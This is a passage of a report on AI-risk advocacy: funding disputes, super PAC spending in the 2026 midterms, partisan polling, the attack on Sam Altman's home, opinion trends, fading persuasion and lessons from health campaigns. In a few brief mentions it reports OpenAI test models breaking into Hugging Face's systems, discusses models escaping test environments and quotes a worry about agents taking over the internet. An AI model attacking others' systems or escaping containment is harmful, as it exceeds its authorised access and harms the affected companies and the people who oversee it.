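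The event was an easy test, though, because the audience was mostly sympathetic and there was no AI researcher on stage to reject Soares's conclusions. A debate with LeCun could go differently. If organisers invited a weaker opponent because people discount critics without relevant expertise, anyone who noticed would have good reason to distrust the campaign.

An experiment could compare all four approaches by randomly assigning people to read one of the four messages or an unrelated text, then asking separately about trust, belief and support for a policy. A week later, the researchers should show everyone a strong objection from a real AI expert and repeat the questions, because a message that exaggerates expert agreement might do well until people hear from someone who disagrees. Adding a group that reads such a message would be worthwhile, provided the researchers correct the exaggeration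 afterwards.

To detect an effect of 0.12 with 80% power, they would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.12² ≈ 1,100

people in each group. Five groups would cost about $8,500 for one round of questions at the price Noah Wilson paid on Prolific. That would be enough to compare each message with the unrelated text on belief, but the differences between the messages are likely to be smaller. If the effect on support for a policy were only 0.02, as in the climate study, the researchers would need about 39,000 people per group to detect it.

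## Answering opponents and avoiding partisan division

When a scientist doubts that AI will cause extinction, campaigners can respond with evidence about AI. But many opponents argue instead about who profits from the warnings and who would pay for the remedy. These claims can be true even if the danger is real, so more evidence of danger won't answer them.

### What critics accuse the campaigns of

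In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was too good at finding security flaws to release publicly, and gave 11 organisations access. Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he compared it to telling people you have built a bomb, are about to drop it on them and will sell them a shelter for $100 million. *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), a technology writer's essay in On my Om, describes Anthropic's manner as "authority posing as confessional cosplay".

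Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* points out that Altman himself has signed warnings about human extinction. That makes him inconsistent, but he could still be right about Anthropic. Campaigners have had a better reply since July, when OpenAI's own test models broke into another company. The break-in showed that AI with dangerous hacking skills was real, whatever Anthropic gained by announcing it. The charge of self-interest also fits companies better than non-profits, which have no model to sell.

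Altman also said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group. Other critics make the related charge that safety rules protect the biggest companies. If a law required every developer to buy a $5 million safety audit, for example, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up with ten employees might close.

Political donations don't settle whether big companies want strict AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has funded a campaign for light regulation, which would be odd if strict rules helped companies like his. But Anthropic has funded the other side. The charge that regulation favours big companies is stronger against audits and licences, which could shut out small competitors, than against a ban on superintelligence, which would mainly restrict the few companies close to building it.

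Critics who say a handful of donors orchestrate the campaigns can point to concentrated funding. The Future of Life Institute is Pause AI's largest single funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more oversight of AI, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

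Campaigners can reply that donors did not invent the public's worries. In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, donors influence which kind of regulation campaigns ask for, because their funding decides which groups can afford staff, lobbyists and adverts.

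The last charge is that campaigns would slow useful technology or let China win. In August, Altman complained that the industry talked too much about extinction and job losses and too little about benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). In October, he argued that the benefits justify accepting some harm, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026).

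The charge that slowing AI development would mean falling behind other countries probably troubles the public most. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. Many people also like using AI. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

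A campaign should admit that delay can do harm. If a pause postponed a cancer drug by two years, some patients would die waiting. Campaigners can still argue that a pause is justified, and they can reduce the harm by specifying which work would stop and which medical tools would stay in use. When opponents raise competition with China, the best reply is to propose an agreement that binds both countries, but campaigners then have to explain how inspectors would catch a country that cheated. Saying that China also fears losing control of AI is not enough, because a government with that fear could still race to build it.

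### The money on each side

Much of the organised opposition in the United States works through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry's side, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes how the group copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which built a large fund, attacked candidates who favoured strict rules and supported friendly ones in both parties.

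Leading the Future has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, can run adverts about issues without naming its donors. The network says it raised $125 million in 2025. The main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. The biggest named donors were Brockman and his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

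The network presents itself as supporting a certain kind of regulation. In *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, one of its strategists told Fox News that it backs "pro-innovation candidates" who see the need for a national framework on AI. Many campaigners want national rules too. The dispute is over whether those rules should override state laws, some of which are stricter than anything Congress has passed. If a campaign asks only for "federal regulation", its opponents could use the same slogan in their adverts.

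On the other side, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 to counter the industry's super PACs. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for the two main networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
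| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

(Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time.)

The success rates of 85% and 59% are weak evidence of persuasion, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Both networks also spent mostly on primaries. HR NEWS cites The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, which found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

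Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for the House in June and blamed AI "oligarchs". But Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him, so the industry's money can't be the whole explanation. His defeat also led OpenAI employees to object so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

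Candidates don't always support their backers' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

### What the midterms showed

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and several of their candidates had campaigned against data centres. Voters also approved nearly all the local measures to restrict them. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 measures in 10 states. The industry won one, in Harwood, North Dakota. In an NBC exit poll cited in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor.

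These results are good evidence that Americans don't want data centres nearby, but weak evidence that voters want a ban on superintelligence. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. The environment came up most (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its makers (13%) and utility bills (10%).

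The researchers also found that opponents of data centres preferred Democratic House candidates by 48% to 25%, and that opposition was still linked to this preference after they accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests the issue helped Democrats, but some voters may have turned against data centres because they already liked a Democrat who opposed them. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and voted Republican anyway. Voters also ranked the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy above data centres.

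Single races are even harder to interpret. Two industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Carson said her defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". But Republicans were losing across the country, and her opponent had also campaigned on children's safety online and phone-free schools. A Republican lobbyist quoted in the same article thought the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. This is an informed opinion, but a campaign would need a poll or an experiment to confirm it.

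### How AI is becoming a party issue

Few voters have time to study AI policy, so many take their cue from politicians they trust or react against those they dislike. An issue becomes partisan when party leaders take opposite sides and voters follow, usually starting with those who pay most attention to politics. Once enough of these voters have followed, a politician who disagrees with the party risks losing a primary, and fewer politicians are left to tell voters that both views are acceptable.

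AI may be at an early stage of this process. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2026 the order had reversed, with 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats more concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. The views of moderates in both parties hardly changed.

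Pew did not test why this happened. Democrats may have come to associate AI with technology billionaires who support Trump, and Republicans may have become more comfortable with AI because he promotes it. Trump called the warnings a "hoax" only after the survey, so that remark can't explain the change.

The size of the gap depends on the question. The table adds an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

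| View in 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | included with the party they lean to | 49% | Pew Research Center |
| Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% | The Pulse of NH |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |
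| Oppose a data centre in their community | 76% | 67% | 52% | Talking Points Memo |
| AI is developing too fast | about three-quarters | not reported | about half | Los Angeles Times |

The two widest partisan gaps, about 25 points each, are over data centres and the pace of development, and Trump has publicly taken a side on both. This fits the idea that voters follow leaders, though the pollsters worded their questions differently. Still, about half of Republicans disagree with him on each issue, and most Republicans want more regulation. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI.

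### Keeping both parties involved

If a campaign became a Democratic cause, its policy could fail even after Democrats won elections. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present. Opponents only have to block a bill in one chamber or persuade the president to veto it.

Campaigns can guard against partisan division by recruiting signatories from the left and the right, as the Future of Life Institute did with Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, though a name that attracts one party's voters may put off the other's. Researchers could test this in a survey experiment by showing people the same statement with conservative signatories, liberal ones or both, and comparing support within each party.

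Campaigns can also ask for specific measures instead of "more regulation", a phrase that reminds many conservatives of government they dislike. For example, a law could require companies to report within 72 hours that a model has escaped its test environment. In Engagious's focus groups, both conservatives and liberals supported such measures. Most Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll also thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

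Specific proposals also make the charge about incumbents easier to check, because anyone can read whether a bill exempts small companies.

The third method is to disclose funding before anyone asks. A useful disclosure lists the large donors, how much they gave and whether they sell AI. HR NEWS notes that the groups calling for tougher rules have a transparency problem of their own. If a campaign receives half its money from Anthropic, some supporters will leave when they find out, but more will probably leave if they find out from an opponent's advert.

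### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, who was carrying a document about "our impending extinction", according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July.

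Other attacks came within days. Someone fired 13 bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Police also arrested two people for allegedly firing a gun outside Altman's house, according to The Week's *AI: The backlash turns violent*. The attacks have no known connection to one another.

The suspect in the firebombing of Sam Altman's home had posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public Discord server over two years. In one he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). He also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

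Pause AI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned the attack. Pause AI and Stop AI said the suspect had never been a member. Stop AI's position was harder to defend because one of its founders had allegedly threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices the previous November. The group said it had removed both founders in 2025.

Critics blamed the campaigns' message as well as their supervision. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that "the rhetoric of the pause/stop crowd is out of control", according to The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even if it doesn't explicitly call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism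 at the University of Bath, replied that it would be wrong to blame such groups for violence merely because they exist, and that ignoring people's concerns can make extremism worse.

Both have a point. Most Americans in the Politico poll thought AI might destroy humanity, and almost none of them will attack anyone, so violence is not a normal response to the idea. But a campaign that reaches 100 million people has to consider the few who are unwell or already drawn to violence. A speaker who says that everyone will die soon and names the executives responsible, but offers no lawful action such as signing a petition, risks provoking those few to attack someone.

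Research on other movements suggests that violence can harm a cause and still increase support for its moderates. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Non-violent protests raised the Democratic presidential vote share in nearby counties by roughly 2%. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two experiments on animal rights and climate activism with 2,772 participants. When one group used radical tactics such as violence or property destruction, participants became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, because it looked more reasonable by comparison.

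In *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026), Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam said that violent outbursts have sometimes given moderates greater credibility. That depends on people being able to tell the movement's groups apart, which is difficult when two of them are called Pause AI and Stop AI. Maxime Fournes, Pause AI's chief executive, feared that the attacks would make the whole movement look bad.

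Navigator Research found that support for regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. So much else happened in those months that the attack could have reduced support slightly without anyone noticing.

Campaigns can lower the risk of violence by moderating their forums, vetting volunteers and reporting threats to the police. They can also give frightened people lawful work. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made non-violent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".

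## Holding support over months and years

To keep public support, campaigners need to know whether it is growing, but poll results conflict. The trend is hard to measure partly because few pollsters ask the same question for long. Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare.

### What the repeated questions show

Pew has the longest yearly series, having asked Americans since 2021 whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks answers since 2023 to a question about AI's harm and good. Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated its April 2025 question on daily life in March 2026, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) adds a result from September.

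These questions measure general dislike of AI. People can dislike it because of deepfakes or a noisy data centre without having thought about extinction. The best series on existential risk comes from YouGov (2023) and YouGov (2025), which both asked how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a result from late 2024 for a question with matching wording.

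| Opinion | Type | Share of Americans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | General dislike | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) | McClain and Park |
| AI does more harm than good | General dislike | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | Gallup |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | General dislike | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) | Quinnipiac University |
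| AI will have a negative effect on society | General dislike | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 47% (June 2025) | YouGov |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | Existential risk | 43% (November 2023), 36% (December 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) | YouGov, MarketingProfs, YouGov |

The trend in public opinion on AI depends on the poll question, so a campaigner who looks at only one could misjudge it. Answers to Quinnipiac's question have turned sharply against AI, answers to Gallup's became more favorable and then less so, and answers to Pew's have hardly changed since 2023. Fear that AI will cause human extinction fell and then recovered, and in June 2025 it was no higher than in late 2023. It has probably risen since. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals are concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while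 the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%.

A commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* objected that the extinction question is ambiguous because it doesn't make clear whether people should factor in how unlikely they think extinction is. That makes any single result hard to interpret, but it matters less for a trend as long as the wording stays the same. A separate 2026 YouGov survey found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but this does not show a fall from 43% because the question was worded differently.

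Most of the high numbers in 2026 polls come from questions that pollsters had not asked before. In September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An NBC poll from March, cited by Fast Company, found that 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. Neither figure measures a change in opinion. There is also no clear evidence that support for a pause has grown. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found 51% for a pause and 25% against. In September 2026, a Politico poll with different wording found that 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

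Overall figures can also hide shifts in opinion. Pew's overall figure was the same in 2026 as in 2023, but concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. In Quinnipiac's series, the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points in a year, while the share expecting more good fell by only 4. The other 7 points came from a fall in the share with no opinion, so campaigns had fewer undecided people left to persuade.

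### How much of the change campaigns caused

Judging by the dates, campaigns can have caused only a little of the souring of public opinion on AI, though campaigners would like to take credit for it and some AI companies would like to blame them.

| Period | Change in opinion | What campaigners did | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | Pew's measure of concern rose 14 points | Pause letter, extinction statement | ChatGPT spread and GPT-4 came out |
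| December 2024 to June 2025 | YouGov's "negative effect" rose 13 points | No major joint statement | More people used chatbots |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | Quinnipiac's "more harm" rose 11 points | Superintelligence statement, Protect What's Human adverts | Job fears, data centre disputes, a lawsuit over Adam Raine's death |
| March to September 2026 | Quinnipiac's "more harm" fell 2 points | Employees' letter, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face |

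General dislike of AI rose steeply in early 2025, when campaigners were between major statements, and stayed flat during their busiest six months ever. This is evidence against the idea that campaigns drive that dislike, though it can't rule out a delayed effect or an effect only on fear of extinction.

The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% over the same eleven months, according to Quinnipiac University. The best-known warnings about AI have little to do with education, so either something else changed people's minds, or a generally negative mood about AI affected their answers to every question.

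Job fears are the strongest rival explanation. In the same polls, the share of respondents expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. McClain and Park break down Pew's figures on both concern and expected job losses by age, so the two can be compared for each age group.

| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024 to 2026 | Change in share more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
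| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The age groups rank in the same order in both columns, but four groups are too few to prove a link. Students who dislike AI for other reasons may also be pessimistic about jobs. There is also evidence against a link. YouGov found that the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31% between August 2024 and June 2025. Views of AI's effect on society got worse over the same period.

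Direct experience is another candidate. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. But people who used AI every week were much more favourable to it than everyone else in YouGov's 2025 survey, so use alone probably doesn't put people off. (People who like AI also use it more.)

*More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in March 65% of Americans opposed having a data centre in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water and noise. It also mentions Dario Amodei's warning of "unusually painful" disruption to jobs, which shows why the causes of public concern are so hard to separate. A chief executive who predicts mass unemployment adds to job fears and also gives campaigners a quotation. The Protect What's Human adverts dealt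 with jobs as well. If they made a welder in Michigan worry about work, a pollster would record a fear about jobs, even though the campaign had caused it.

The timing of changes in public support can't show whether a campaign caused them, because the whole country was exposed to the campaign and to other events at the same time. Campaigners also tend to launch when AI is already in the news. Only a trial that ran a campaign in some regions and not others could show how much it contributed.

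### What the Hugging Face incident did to opinion

Many campaigners expect a serious accident to do what argument can't. July 2026 gave them a partial test, and general dislike of AI barely responded. Quinnipiac University called its September figure "little changed" from March. The share of people who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society went from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March, according to The Straits Times. Each poll has a margin of about 3 points, so the margin on the difference is

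√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2

and a rise of 3 points could be chance.

One explanation is that people missed the story, as most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had. A campaign may need to tell people about an incident like this, in which one software company's models attacked another company's computers and there were no deaths or pictures. By October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to an ABC News poll reported by The Pulse of NH. The news may therefore have made some people worry about hacking, but nobody can tell whether it did without results for the same question from before July.

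The polls also asked about daily life and society, which a break-in at Hugging Face doesn't change for most people. A campaign that wants to be ready for the next incident should ask YouGov's extinction question every month, because it costs little to ask and opinion from before an incident can't be measured afterwards.

### How quickly persuasion fades

Political scientists have tested how long a campaign's effect on opinion lasts by going back to people later. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw worked with the re-election campaign of Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, which let them choose at random where and when about $2 million of his adverts would run. Support for Perry rose strongly in the week the adverts were on air, but the effect had almost disappeared a week or so later.

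The effects of written arguments seem to last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) had people read newspaper opinion pieces and found that about half the original effect remained after a month. Conversation produced the most durable result. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla sent canvassers to talk to voters in Miami for about ten minutes each. The canvassers asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and the drop in prejudice lasted at least three months.

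These experiments covered subjects other than AI, and people may forget a message about a governor in a well-known contest more easily than a warning about the end of the world. But the results fit the common-sense view that people pay more attention when they have to put a view into words, as they do in a doorstep conversation, than when they watch a television advert.

If a February advert's effect had faded as fast as that of Perry's, none of it would have been left by the November election. To deal with this, a campaign can either spend its money shortly before a decision such as a committee vote, or get people to do something lasting while they still care, such as joining a local group. The second option costs less to repeat. None of the experiments on AI messages described earlier followed people long enough to show how quickly the effects fade, so anyone using them to plan a year-long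 campaign has to guess.

### When attention moves on

People can keep an opinion and stop caring about it. The economist Anthony Downs described the pattern in 1972, in an essay about the environment called *Up and Down with Ecology*. His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

1. The problem exists and worries experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. Some dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved.
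3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. They get discouraged, bored or frightened of thinking about it, and interest declines.
5. Another issue takes over, and this one stays in the background with occasional revivals.

Downs thought the issue-attention cycle was most likely for problems that hurt only a minority, that arise from arrangements which benefit many people, and that don't stay exciting for long. AI risk fits the first two conditions closely. Nobody has yet suffered the harm that the campaigns warn about most, and half of Americans say AI is good for them personally. AI risk may fit the third condition less well, because the subject could hold people's interest for longer.

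In the autumn of 2026, the United States seemed to be between the second and third stages. Public alarm was high, and voters were starting to hear how a slowdown might hold back medical research or weaken the country's position against China. Most respondents to a CBS News poll in September said the country had to develop AI faster than China.

Downs's cycle describes how public interest falls but doesn't predict when or how far. The dip in the Gallup and YouGov series after 2023 looks like his fourth stage, but both recovered within about two years, and his sequence allows for only occasional revivals. Pew's concern figure slipped by only 2 points before it recovered. Campaigners can still use Downs's observation that the agencies and programmes people create while interest is high tend to outlast it. Unlike a petition, a law that makes companies report escaped models will keep producing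 reports, and headlines, in years without protests.

### Warnings with nothing to show for them

The third danger is that people may stop heeding warnings after false alarms. Weather researchers have studied this most, because forecasters issue thousands of warnings and can count the false ones. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher when the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But Dow and Cutter (1998) interviewed people in South Carolina after two hurricanes in one summer and found that an unnecessary evacuation order had little to do with whether they left the next time. The residents could see that the storm had been real and had gone somewhere else.

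LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide whether to treat roads against ice, using forecasts that varied in how often they were wrong. People followed the advice less when false alarms were very frequent, though the effect was small. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more than modestly reducing the number of false alarms.

For AI, the lesson is to watch how a forecast will look after the date has passed. Take two that earlier came up: Marcus Williams's 70% chance of catastrophe within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and Evan Hubinger's chance of a little over 10% within a decade. Suppose a listener starts out undecided between the forecaster and a sceptic who says 1%. If the period then passes safely, the listener's belief in the forecaster should become

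(1 − forecast) / ((1 − forecast) + 0.99)

For the 70% forecast this is 0.30 / 1.29, or 23%. For the 10% forecast it is 0.90 / 1.89, or 48%. The forecaster who said 10% loses almost none of the listener's belief, while the one who said 70% loses more than half of it and probably won't restore it by pointing out that the forecast was conditional.

Forecasts of extinction also can't give campaigners a record of being right, because the public can see them fail but nobody would be left to see one come true. Campaigners who want such a record need to predict smaller things that people can check. A scientist who had said in 2025 that AI models would soon break out of a test environment would have been in a strong position in August 2026. Amodei's worry that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months can also be checked, and the period it covers ends in September 2027.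 Few people will remember that he said "could", so any campaign that repeats the line should decide now what it will say if no takeover has happened by then.

The 2023 pause letter is different because it asked for a six-month pause and gave no date for a disaster. The six months ended in September 2023 with no pause and no catastrophe, and an opponent can fairly ask what the emergency was. Campaigners can't reply, as engineers did about the Y2K bug, that the precautions worked, because no one took them. They can truthfully answer that the letter warned about where the technology was going, and that its signatories disagreed about how soon it would get there. If they say instead that we were lucky in 2023, they have to explain how GPT-4, which now looks weak, could have been the danger.

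The letter may also have lowered its supporters' perceived efficacy, because people who sign a demand and see everyone ignore it may conclude that signing doesn't work.

### Keeping people involved

A group's size depends as much on who leaves as on who joins. If the same number join every month and the same share of members drop out, membership settles at

new members per month / share who leave per month

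If 100 people join a group each month and 20% of its members leave, it levels off at 500 members. Cutting the monthly loss to 10% would double that to 1,000 without any extra advertising.

Political scientist Hahrie Han studied what keeps people involved by comparing strong and weak local chapters of American civic associations in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014). The weak chapters mostly worked alone or sent out easy requests. The strong ones also gave volunteers real responsibility, trained them and had them work together, so people came back partly for the company. Han observed the chapters rather than assigning their methods at random, so some may have had better volunteers to begin with.

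Small repeated actions have a more mixed record. In a 1966 experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked Californians to put a small road-safety sign in a window. Two weeks later, 76% of those who had agreed accepted a large, ugly sign in their garden, compared with 17% of people who had not been approached before. Later studies of this technique have generally found much smaller effects. Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014) found that people who gave token support in public were less likely to help further than those who gave it in private, apparently because they had already made a good impression on others. A private email to a senator may therefore be a better first step than a public badge on a social media profile.

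Pause AI has done the most to build local groups. It started in the Netherlands in 2023, soon after the pause letter, and now has volunteers in several countries who run their own meetings and protests. The international halt it demands is a long way off, so the British branch has chosen goals it could reach sooner. In 2025 it accused Google of breaking a promise by releasing a model before publishing a full account of its safety tests. Dozens of people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that June, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed the group's open letter on the subject, as TIME reported. Google said it was keeping its commitments, but the volunteers had seen politicians take up their complaint within two months of the protest.

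It is harder to tell whether Pause AI keeps its supporters. The press reported over 300 people at its London march in February 2026 and "hundreds" in November, so turnout may or may not have grown. Even steady turnout wouldn't show that supporters stayed, because nearly everyone in the crowd could be new. It would help if Pause AI published how many of February's marchers came back.

ControlAI, a British non-profit, lobbies politicians first and asks members of the public to contact their own representatives. It began with a handful of supporters in Parliament and announced each new one, so it always had progress to report. Its total of more than 100 is easier to check than most campaign figures because the supporters are named and The Guardian reported on them in December 2025. But they make up about 7% of the roughly 1,450 members of the two Houses, and signing a statement is much easier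 than voting against one's party.

Partial wins can weaken a campaign. When Anthropic agreed in September to let in outside evaluators, a campaign could reasonably have celebrated. Some supporters would then have stopped taking part, and the companies would gladly have agreed that the problem was under control. Organisers can reduce this risk by saying in advance what the next step is and giving the people who won the last one a part in it.

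## What campaigns on smoking, drugs and vaccines achieved

The current campaigns on AI risk are all less than four years old, so nobody knows yet whether the concern they raise will lead to lasting laws. Governments and charities have run health campaigns for more than sixty years, and researchers have measured the effects of many of them.

### How much a typical campaign changes

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns* (Snyder, Fleming-Milici and colleagues, 2004) combined evaluations of American campaigns on subjects such as smoking, seat belts and diet. It reported that campaigns changed the behaviour of about 8% of the population on average in the short term, but the effect varied widely between types of campaign.

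| What the campaign did | Average change in the share of people doing as it asked |
|---|---|
| Warned of penalties, such as fines for not wearing a seat belt | 17 points |
| Promoted a new behaviour, without penalties | 5 points |
| Tried to prevent a behaviour | 3 points |
| Tried to stop an existing behaviour, without penalties | 3 points |

For a campaign not backed by fines, 3 to 5 percentage points is a fairer benchmark than 8. A later synthesis of 63 studies also found a smaller average effect on behaviour, a correlation of 0.05. *U.S. health campaign effectiveness* (Snyder and Hamilton, 2000) treats a correlation of 0.09 as roughly 9% more people changing their behaviour, so 0.05 would mean about 5%. The later synthesis found that campaigns increased knowledge but did not reliably make people more confident that they could do what the campaign asked.

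*Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour* (Wakefield, Loken and Hornik, 2010) reviewed the evidence subject by subject and concluded that campaigns work best when they ask for something people do once or occasionally, such as getting vaccinated, and when the service is easy to get. Campaigns are less effective against habits, addiction and heavy competing advertising, and their effects often fade when the adverts stop. Campaigns on alcohol had little success, except those against drink-driving.

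Calling a senator is an occasional act, which favours AI campaigns, although the caller may never learn whether it made any difference.

### Changing habits and changing laws

Health campaigns mostly ask people to do something for themselves, whereas a campaign for an AI treaty needs politicians to act. But a law also binds people the campaign never persuaded.

Some health campaigns lead to laws. Wakefield and colleagues give the example of adverts about second-hand smoke, which might not persuade smokers to quit but could win public support for banning smoking in certain places. The ban could then persuade them to quit.

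Researchers have seldom measured this indirect route. *Using media to impact health policy-making*, a systematic review, includes only 10 evaluations, one of them based on interviews with 20 people who took part in a Pakistani television show about the health of mothers and babies. Awareness also doesn't seem to turn automatically into support for policy. *A Systematic Scoping Review of Media Campaigns to Develop a Typology* notes that many campaigns on childhood obesity failed to mobilise the public behind wider measures.

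An AI campaign can't use the average effect of health campaigns to predict how many people it will persuade to support a ban. The history of smoking is more useful because it includes changes in both behaviour and law.

### Smoking and the promotion of doubt

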